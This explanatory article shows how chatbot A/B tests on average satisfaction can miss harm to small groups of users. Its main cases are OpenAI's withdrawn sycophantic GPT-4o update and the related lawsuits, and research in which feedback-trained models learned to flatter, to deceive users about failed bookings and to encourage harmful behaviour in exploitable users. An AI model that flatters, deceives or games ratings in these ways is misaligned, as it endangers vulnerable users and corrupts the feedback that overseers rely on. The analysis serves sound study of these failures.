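# When a chatbot update raises average satisfaction but harms some users

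## What an average satisfaction score measures and what it leaves out

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Its answers come from a language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue a conversation, and the company that runs the chatbot changes this model often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in the year after its launch in ChatGPT. An update may make the answers warmer or longer, or make the model more likely to refuse a request. Before releasing an update to everyone, companies usually test it on a small share of users and compare it with the old version on a few averages, such as the share of ratings that are thumbs-up or the share of people who come back.

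An average satisfaction score can rise while the new version behaves worse towards some users. They may be few, like users in a mental health crisis. They may spend many hours a day with the chatbot, or ask about subjects, such as suicide, that make up a small part of all conversations. The average can still rise because higher ratings elsewhere can outweigh the lower ratings from these users. The score also depends on what people like and on who chooses to click thumbs up or thumbs down.

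### How a company tries out an update

At OpenAI, a candidate model first goes through offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared conversations without real users. Staff experts then talk to it, and OpenAI also tests its safety. If it still looks like an improvement, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a computer randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old, and the company compares the two groups. Because only chance decides who gets which version, the groups should be similar in everything else, so a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the update.

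OpenAI lists three kinds of evidence from these tests: thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the choices users sometimes make between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns, such as how often people return. It calls all of these "aggregate metrics".

In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta describes how it improved the models behind the artificial characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In a typical test, a random 10% of traffic got the new version for a week while another 10% kept the current one. Meta then computed two measures for each group. "Engagement breadth" is the share of periods in that week in which a user was active, averaged over all users in the group. "Engagement depth" is the group's total activity divided by the number of users who were active at all. The test result is the percentage by which the new version's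 mean exceeds the old one's. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after launch raised both measures, by as much as 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose that each user has two possible ratings, $Y(1)$ under the new version and $Y(0)$ under the old. The effect of the update on that user is $Y(1)-Y(0)$. Nobody can observe this effect, because each user in the test gets only one version. But random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average treatment effect, which is the mean of these differences over everyone in the test.

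The same quantity exists for any part of the users. A segment is a group with a shared feature, such as age or amount of use, and its segment effect is the mean difference within the group. Statisticians call this a conditional average treatment effect, which *Causal Inference* (2025) defines as the expected value of $Y(1)-Y(0)$ among individuals with given characteristics. If the segments cover every user exactly once, and segment $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the users and has the effect $\tau_k$, then

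$$\text{average treatment effect} = \sum_k p_k\,\tau_k .$$

Now take an update after which 98% of users rate the chatbot 0.1 point higher on a five-point scale, while 2% rate it 2 points lower. The average treatment effect is

$$0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times (-2) = 0.098 - 0.040 = 0.058 .$$

The average score rises, so the update looks like a modest success. But in a service with a million users, the scores of 20,000 people have fallen by two points out of a possible four.

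With these numbers, the mean would fall only if each member of the small group lost more than 4.9 points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. Even if every one of them went from the best rating to the worst, the mean would still rise by 0.018, so harm to the 2% could never show up as a drop in the overall score. Testing more users wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the 0.058 rise more precise.

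*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) uses sets of graphs with an average effect of 0.1 to show that the same average can result from very different individual effects. In one graph everybody gains the same small amount, in another some people gain and others lose, and in a third most people are unaffected while a few gain a great deal. In the paper's medical example, a drug that raises survival by 25 percentage points may save 250 of every 1,000 patients and hurt nobody, or it may save 350 and kill 100.

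### Why companies use averages all the same

The average effect is a good place to start. In a randomised test, the difference between the two groups is an unbiased estimate of it, as Gelman and colleagues point out, and that estimate uses all the data. Differences between segments are much harder to estimate precisely. If users are split in half, the difference between the two segment effects has twice the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of the overall effect. If that difference is also half as large, a test needs 16 times as many users to detect it as reliably as the overall effect.

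An overall mean also leaves little room for cherry-picking. If people can choose which segment of users to report, the team can nearly always find one that gained and a critic one that lost. When the update affects everyone in much the same way, the average is the right measure.

Averages from live tests also catch real failures. Meta's twelfth version did unusually well offline, where a scoring model rated its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users. But in the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had fitted the model to the scoring model's quirks.

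The average can't show whether the gains to some users justify the losses to others. In the 98% and 2% example, the gains add up to 98,000 points per million users and the losses to 40,000, so someone who weighs every point equally should release the update. That may be sensible if the 2% are people who dislike the new formatting, but hardly anyone would accept the same arithmetic if those users had asked about an overdose and got a worse answer.

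### Three ways to miss a harm

The example so far involves dilution. The people whom the update harms do give lower ratings, and those ratings do enter the mean, where everyone else's small gains outweigh them. This is a fault of aggregation, and the remedy is to aggregate less. Say that each arm of the test has 100,000 users and that ratings have a standard deviation of one point. A segment of 2% then has 2,000 users per arm, enough to measure its effect to within about 0.06 of a point. A loss of 2 points would be impossible to overlook, provided that the company thought of looking at that segment. (If it doesn't know which feature the harmed users share, it needs statistical methods that search for one.)

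Splitting the score by segment does not help when people like what harms them. If the 2% in the example instead came to rely on a chatbot that agrees with everything they believe, and rated it 0.3 point higher for that, the average treatment effect would be 0.104. A breakdown by segment would show the users who are worse off as the most satisfied group. The problem is that the company measured whether people were pleased when it needed to know whether they were better off. This can happen in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), although users in its A/B test had seemed to like it.

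*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta experiment that trained a chatbot to collect more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to answers. The researchers built a second model to predict how likely an answer was to get a heart, and rewarded the chatbot for answers with high predictions, as well as for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, trained with no weight, a moderate weight or a large weight on hearts. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the large one. Hearts are rare, at about one per thousand messages, so a 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000.

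In offline tests, meanwhile, the helpfulness score dropped by 4% for the moderate version and by 16% for the other, and safety scores fell for both. One reason for the tension is that people seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing was right, so the predictor sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores.

Han and colleagues also broke the test results down by what people used the chatbot for. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. These users may have benefited, but the experiment didn't measure how they fared. It doesn't prove that lonely users were harmed either, because the drops in helpfulness and safety were measured for the model as a whole. Anyone worried about flattery or dependence would check these conversations first, yet on a satisfaction dashboard they look like the update's best result. Determining whether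 these users were helped or harmed would require a different outcome, such as a clinician's judgement of the answers or a later measure of the users' well-being.

In the remaining case, harmed users don't rate the chatbot or have already stopped using it. Most people never rate anything. In the study of a programming assistant in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users produced about 36,000 turns of conversation in nine weeks, and about 200 turns, or 0.6%, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The people who do rate are not a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that people may mostly rate what was notably helpful or notably bad.

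There is some evidence against counting on satisfaction scores to over-represent serious failures. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) interviewed people about imagined chatbot failures. They readily chose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for unhelpful answers, but when a scenario seemed potentially harmful, some skipped the buttons and looked for a reporting link or customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot itself. The satisfaction score doesn't include complaints made in these ways.

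Suppose both of the original groups, 98% and 2% of users, gave the old version an average rating of 4. If everyone in the large group still answers the survey under the new version but only one in ten of the small group does, the measured gain rises from 0.058 to about 0.096 because most of the bad ratings are missing. In a breakdown by segment, the small group's result would rest on the few who answered, who may well be those the update hurt least. If no one in the small group answered, the breakdown would have no data on that group.

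An average taken only over users who stay has a similar error, because it leaves out those who quit. Meta's depth measure is one such average. Suppose ninety users send 20 messages a week and ten send 2, which makes 18.2 messages per active user. If the new version drives the ten away before they send anything, the average rises to 20, an increase of nearly 10%, although nobody has sent more messages. The breadth measure guards against this by counting absent users as zeros, but a little extra activity among the other ninety can offset those zeros, which is another case of dilution. To correct the error, a company has to keep counting everyone it assigned to a version, including those who quit, and choose conversations for review at random, whether or not anyone rated them.

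### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) is probably the fullest public statement of a chatbot's success metrics. OpenAI writes that it doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

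The first of these is a good aim, but the statement gives no method for measuring it. Whether users return is easy to measure but harder to interpret, because people come back both when they find the chatbot useful and when they can't stop using it. OpenAI concedes in the same text that GPT-4o failed in rare instances to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some of the users who showed those signs may well have been counted as returning daily.

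Later statements keep the emphasis. "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," declares OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Nick Turley, who is in charge of the product, explained in BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), a podcast interview from March, that he looks at weekly active users and many other figures "in aggregate". Asked to divide a hundred points among his metrics, he put them all on long-term retention, meaning whether enough people come back in three months. Three months is a great improvement on a week, because people whom the chatbot has let down have time to leave and show up as a loss. It does nothing about harm that people like. Retention may not even be much of an independent check on likes: Han and colleagues found that a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was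 still active in the second week. (That is a correlation, and hearts need not be what kept people there.)

Anthropic has taken the opposite view of return rates. *Claude is a space to think*, its February 2026 statement on why it won't show advertisements, says that time spent and frequency of return "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful". It argues that the most useful conversation might be a short one that leads to no further conversation. That seems right, but the statement doesn't name a measure that Anthropic uses instead.

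Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Dastin (2025), in *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot*, that his division tracks the usual counts of active users but optimises for the rate of successful sessions, which an AI model helps to determine from anonymised logs. Suleyman (2025), in *Human-centered AI*, added that Microsoft was "not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time". Unlike thumbs ratings, a measure taken from logs can cover people who never click on anything. But the rate is still an average over all sessions. Suleyman also described what the model extracts as sentiment, and a user whom the chatbot has just flattered is likely to express a lot of positive sentiment.

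Companies also use overall figures as evidence that a change did no harm. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from its trial of advertisements in ChatGPT. If those metrics are means, it could be that the advertisements changed no one's trust, or that 98% of users gained 0.04 of a point and 2% lost 1.96 points.

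## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a chatbot that did well in its A/B test and then turned out badly. OpenAI published a postmortem on 2 May, a few days after the withdrawal. The other main account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), appeared in the New York Times in November and draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published the week of the withdrawal.

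### How the update passed its tests

In early 2023, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track ChatGPT use by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later oversaw the April 2025 update, remembers the decision as controversial inside the company. By the time of that update, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI.

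Engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They took the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and tried them out on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither account gives the size of HH's lead, the number of people in the test or the length of the test.

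HH also had to get through hands-on testing by staff, which OpenAI calls a vibe check. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat service, to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because it determines whether OpenAI lacked good information about the flattery or had it and let the metrics outweigh it. The employees' account seems more likely, since several insiders gave it, while OpenAI was explaining its own mistake. The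 Slack discussion may also never have reached the formal record of the tests.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so the testers had no number to compare with the A/B result. Such a test was feasible, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats its absence as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely. OpenAI says it went ahead "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

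The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The most vocal users hated the new version and immediately complained about absurd flattery. One user, as a joke, pitched a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI watched the feedback for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

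### The return to GG

The version that came back was GG, released in late March. It was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, which takes in GG as well as HH. But GG was also better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. (*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, has OpenAI going back to a version from November 2024. OpenAI's own wording, "the previous GPT‑4o version", fits GG better.)

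If GG was also the version OpenAI tested HH against, the test had another flaw, because any harm that both versions do equally cancels out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GG strengthens a dangerous delusion in 10 of every 100,000 users and HH in 12. Even a perfect test would measure the update's effect as 2 per 100,000, although HH harms 12. Flattery can also increase a lot over a series of updates without any test measuring the total, if each update adds a little and is compared only with the version before it.

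### Why the model learned to flatter

OpenAI traced the problem to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. In this stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reward correctness or safety, and others reward what users like. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

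A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose that a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and that the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has the weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the total scores are

$$\text{frank} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w .$$

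| Weight on thumbs ($w$) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the frank answer until the thumbs signal has a third of the weight, and after that it favours the flattering one. If two changes to the training each shift the balance by 0.2, an engineer who tests them one at a time will see no problem, because the problem appears only when both go into the same model. OpenAI gave no weights, but it similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually and that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The other changes concerned fresher data and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

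This explanation is plausible, and employees told the Times much the same thing, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. But OpenAI called it an early assessment. The obvious check would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery disappears, and OpenAI hasn't published such a test.

If the explanation is right, the A/B test was not an independent check on the training, because thumbs ratings had helped to shape HH and were also among the metrics OpenAI used to judge it. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to get more of them in a test, whether or not its answers have improved. Return rates may not have been a very independent check either. OpenAI admitted that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show in enough detail how sycophantic the model was. Splitting the same ratings by type of user wouldn't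 have exposed the harm, because people liked the behavior that caused it.

Users in the test liked HH, but many people mocked it after its release. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A possible reason for the different reactions is that users enjoy an occasional compliment but get irritated by repeated ones. However, neither the people who complain in public nor those who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are a random sample of users. OpenAI hasn't published HH's ratings or return rates after the release, so nobody outside the company can tell whether average satisfaction fell that weekend or stayed high.

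OpenAI promised afterwards to test for sycophancy before a release and to block a release over worrying behaviour even if the A/B test looked good. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers, which might catch irritating behaviour sooner but would probably attract few people in a crisis. It promised better A/B tests too, but did not mention breaking down the results by type of user.

### The people who came to harm

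In March 2025, before HH came out, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a stream of odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Such a search might have shown the company how common these cases were.

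The reporters found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had signed up in 2024 for help with schoolwork. He began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025. It sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. He took his own life in April. Other people came to believe that they lived in a simulation or could speak with spirits.

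Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, spent weeks on a mathematical theory that ChatGPT had assured him was a breakthrough. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against OpenAI, cites an analysis of his chat logs by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. According to the complaint, it also told Brooks that he needed a paid subscription to take the theory further, and he bought one immediately. Engagement metrics count a user who keeps returning and starts paying as a success.

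OpenAI and its critics agree that some users are at greater risk than others, but they disagree about how many are at risk. Altman spoke of "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the problem, because people prone to delusional thinking could make up 5% to 15% of the population. That range counts people who might be vulnerable, and most of them may never come to harm. The 50 cases the reporters happened to find are a minimum, and there is no comparison group to show how many of those people would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI's later estimates are better evidence of how common such problems are, because they come from a sample of conversations.

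The conflict between the metrics and the safety of these users continued after HH. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated people less and challenged delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the children's media group Common Sense Media, judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Yet in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, and some of its users grieved.

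### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death suits. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve such suits, so that a single court handles the steps before trial. In August 2026 another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

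Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed suits on 14 October, accusing the company of harming children and misleading adults about ChatGPT's safety. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that dozens of private suits were also pending by then, and that no court had established the states' allegations. The number of suits overstates how much separate evidence there is, because the eight states share the same lawyers and large passages of their complaints are identical, as Bernard and Hendrix found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

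OpenAI responded to the states by telling Levy (2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*) that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That may well be true, but the average shows little about the teenagers in these lawsuits. If 99% of teenage users spent 12 minutes a day and 1% spent four hours, the average would be about 14 minutes.

OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the deaths. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that in the Raine case, OpenAI argued that Adam's own misuse of the chatbot had caused or contributed to the harm, to the extent that anything could count as a cause. The plaintiffs rely heavily on chat logs, which are strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote but can't show what would have happened to the same person with a less flattering chatbot, or with none. OpenAI's defence is more legal than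 factual in three Florida suits over a mass shooting. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product.

Many of the cases have little to do with HH itself. Raine was already discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, weeks before HH's release. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, more than nine months after OpenAI withdrew HH. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for coming off her seizure medication over about 25 days and urged her to hide this from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The family of Mathias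 Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, told LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) that his conversations became troubling in January 2026. He died in late April, about ten weeks after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app, so at least the last of those conversations must have been with a different model.

If the allegations are true, several versions of ChatGPT were dangerous over more than a year. That would be a more serious problem than one bad update, and it would make the deaths weaker evidence about what the April update changed.

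### How much the case proves

The updated model did well on OpenAI's metrics even though OpenAI itself considers the model's behaviour harmful. This is in both accounts, although the company had good reason to prefer a different story. According to both, people who simply talked to the model noticed something that the metrics had missed.

The episode doesn't prove that a measured group of users did worse under HH while the average rose, because OpenAI has published no results for separate groups of users. The flattery reached everyone, and the update may have changed the chatbot's behaviour in much the same way for all users but affected their lives very differently. Someone with a silly business idea laughs at the praise, while someone who has begun to suspect that the world is a simulation takes it as confirmation. This seems likely and fits what clinicians told the Times, but it remains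 a hypothesis. Testing it would require comparing the well-being and ratings of vulnerable people who got HH with those of similar people who got the older version.

The court cases haven't yet made such data public. Florida's complaint relies on newspaper reports and published research to describe ChatGPT's sycophancy. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another suit over GPT-4o, quotes OpenAI's public admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

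More information may become public. In June 2026 New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for records, on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the demand covers how the company keeps users engaged and how it handles sycophancy. The records could therefore include the results of the HH test. But OpenAI wasn't looking for psychological distress when it ran that test, so the records may contain little more than what users clicked on and whether they came back, unless the company kept the conversations and someone reads them.

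## Training experiments in which a model learns to treat some users worse

OpenAI believes that training on thumbs ratings helped make its April update flatter everyone. Such training can also produce a chatbot that behaves well towards most people and badly towards a few. This can happen when most users rate good advice highly, a few prefer advice that harms them, and the conversation reveals which kind of user is writing. The model then earns the highest average rating by giving each group the advice it rates highly.

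### Why the highest average rating can include harm

Suppose that people rate a therapy chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. Most users give sound advice an 8 and give a 2 to an answer that encourages a bad habit. The other 2% give sound advice a 4 and encouragement a 9. With these invented numbers, the chatbot could behave in three ways:

| Behaviour of the chatbot | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92 |
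| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
| Encouragement for the 2% only | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 |

Training pushes the model towards the behaviour that gets the most reward, which here is encouraging only the 2%. An A/B test against the version that gives everyone sound advice would show the average rating rising by 0.1, with the harmed users' ratings rising from 4 to 9.

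To behave like this, the model needs some clue about who is writing. Let $p$ be the probability, given everything in the conversation, that the user belongs to the 2%. Encouragement earns more than sound advice only if

$$9p + 2(1-p) > 4p + 8(1-p), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \tfrac{6}{11} \approx 0.55 .$$

To raise the probability from 2% to 55%, a clue has to be about 60 times as common among these users as among everyone else. If half of all users preferred encouragement, a clue 1.2 times as common would be enough. So a model can benefit from targeting a very small group only if something in the conversation identifies its members quite clearly, such as a personal detail they mention or one stored in the chatbot's memory.

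Ratings from users are riskier in this respect than ratings from paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, so the model can learn to exploit only the weaknesses that many annotators share. Users score the answers to their own questions, so the conversation can give the model information about the person scoring it.

### A therapy chatbot trained on simulated ratings

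In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training has this effect. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used it in four settings: therapy conversations, travel and restaurant bookings, advice on risky decisions, and political questions.

In the therapy setting, a simulated user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence, and the chatbot answers once. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, invented thousands of these users, each with a job, a history and character traits. A copy of Llama played the user and rated the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to make the thumbs-up answers more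 likely and the thumbs-down answers less likely. Then they collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

In the first experiments, all users were exploitable, meaning they gave good ratings to answers that harmed them. The chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. One fictional user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her on how to hide it. In the booking setting, the booking system always failed, and the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded.

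Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users sensible. The profiles of exploitable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving nearly everyone else proper advice.

How the researchers picked training examples may have helped the model learn to treat exploitable users worse. Only a sixteenth of the conversations counted as positive, so if exploitable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of the conversations could supply almost a third of the positive examples. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have a similar bias, since they come from the few people who feel strongly enough to click.

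### How the model told users apart

A profile that more or less describes the user as gullible is an unrealistically clear clue, so the researchers tried others, this time with half of the users exploitable. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. Exploitable users preferred red, with details such as a lucky red armband, and the others preferred blue. The chatbot learned to target the red group even faster than it had the gullible users, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone described as gullible. A company that compares age groups, or light and heavy users, would be unlikely to find a harm that depends on a trait like favourite colour.

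The researchers also removed the profiles and made the two groups' messages hard to tell apart. The chatbot distinguished the groups poorly after one message but easily after two. When the opening messages were identical and only the later conversation could distinguish the groups, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users.

If only 2% of users were exploitable, a model with these error rates would give harmful answers to 15 exploitable users and 196 others out of every 1,000. With the ratings in the example above, the average would fall, and training would then push the model away from this behaviour. Williams and colleagues also expect the error rates to depend on how many users are exploitable. Their experiments show that a model can target 2% of users when the clue is obvious and half of users when it is faint, but targeting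 2% from a faint clue would be much harder.

### Safety tests, added safety data and filtering

Standard tests didn't detect the problem. The researchers used a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, which measure whether a model changes its quiz answers or its feedback on a piece of work to suit the user's stated opinion. In the therapy setting with 2% exploitable users, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original model, probably because the tests contain nothing resembling a dependent user with a gambling problem and so never triggered the harmful behaviour.

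Adding safety data made the test scores more misleading. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe and unsafe answers into the training data, up to 75% of the total in some runs. The chatbot remained about as harmful in therapy conversations, but its test scores improved, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the extra data had worked.

Filtering was somewhat more effective. Before each round of training, another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed the conversations it classified as harmful. This often reduced the harm, although none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users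 out of booking instead. The filter missed this even though it had access to the failed bookings and instructions to treat hidden errors as deception.

GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the harmful therapy answers when it read the training conversations. To find targeted harm, someone has to examine answers to the kinds of users whose ratings the model was trained on, and outsiders rarely have those conversations.

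### How far the result carries over to real users

Llama was prompted to play the exploitable users in this experiment, and no real people took part. The study therefore shows what training does if such people exist, rate responses this way and the model can recognize them, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues explain that repeated training on real people's ratings would be expensive and, in settings like these, ethically doubtful. The models were also small. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, became harmful after the same kind of training, but the 2% result comes from the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

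Later work supports the assumption that people can approve of a chatbot that harms them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbot advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of a worse choice five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated them as helpful. Unlike Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned its behaviour from ratings, these advisers were given their objective.

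Vulnerability may also be less stable than the simulation assumes. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's responses to manipulative answers varied with framing, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. If so, the same person may be easy to exploit on a bad night but not the next morning. Harm would then be concentrated in certain conversations, and comparing fixed groups of users would dilute it.

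A few people can also steer this kind of training on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user's ratings can change a model's behaviour for everyone while its score on a general knowledge test stays level.

### Meta's training on real reactions

Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions is the closest counterpart with real users. Han and colleagues weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three versions of the chatbot, and weighted predicted Love reactions at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Love reactions rose by up to 28%, but helpfulness fell somewhat.

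People often put a heart on a friendly goodbye, and training on hearts also raised the share of answers containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the large one. The version with the large weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline answer ends by asking what is wrong. Another answer, which is predicted to be more likely to get a heart, leaves out the question and lists resources instead. A mildly annoyed user may prefer the second answer, but a lonely one may feel dismissed.

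On a fixed set of prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, the violation rate rose from 11.4% to 12.8% with the moderate weight on hearts and to 12.7% with the large one. The separate safety reward may explain why the increase was small even with the large weight. But we can't tell from a fixed set of prompts which real users would get the additional unsafe answers.

The experiment neither confirms nor rules out the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Its breakdown by type of use covers only hearts, and Han and colleagues gave no results by age, amount of use or vulnerability.

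Han and colleagues also suggest using predicted hearts as a release check, alongside checks of safety and accuracy. Across ten earlier model versions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Only the safety and accuracy checks could catch harmful behavior that users like.

### Warmer models and sad users

Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot more cheerful and led it to use more exclamation marks. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, especially with users who say they are sad.

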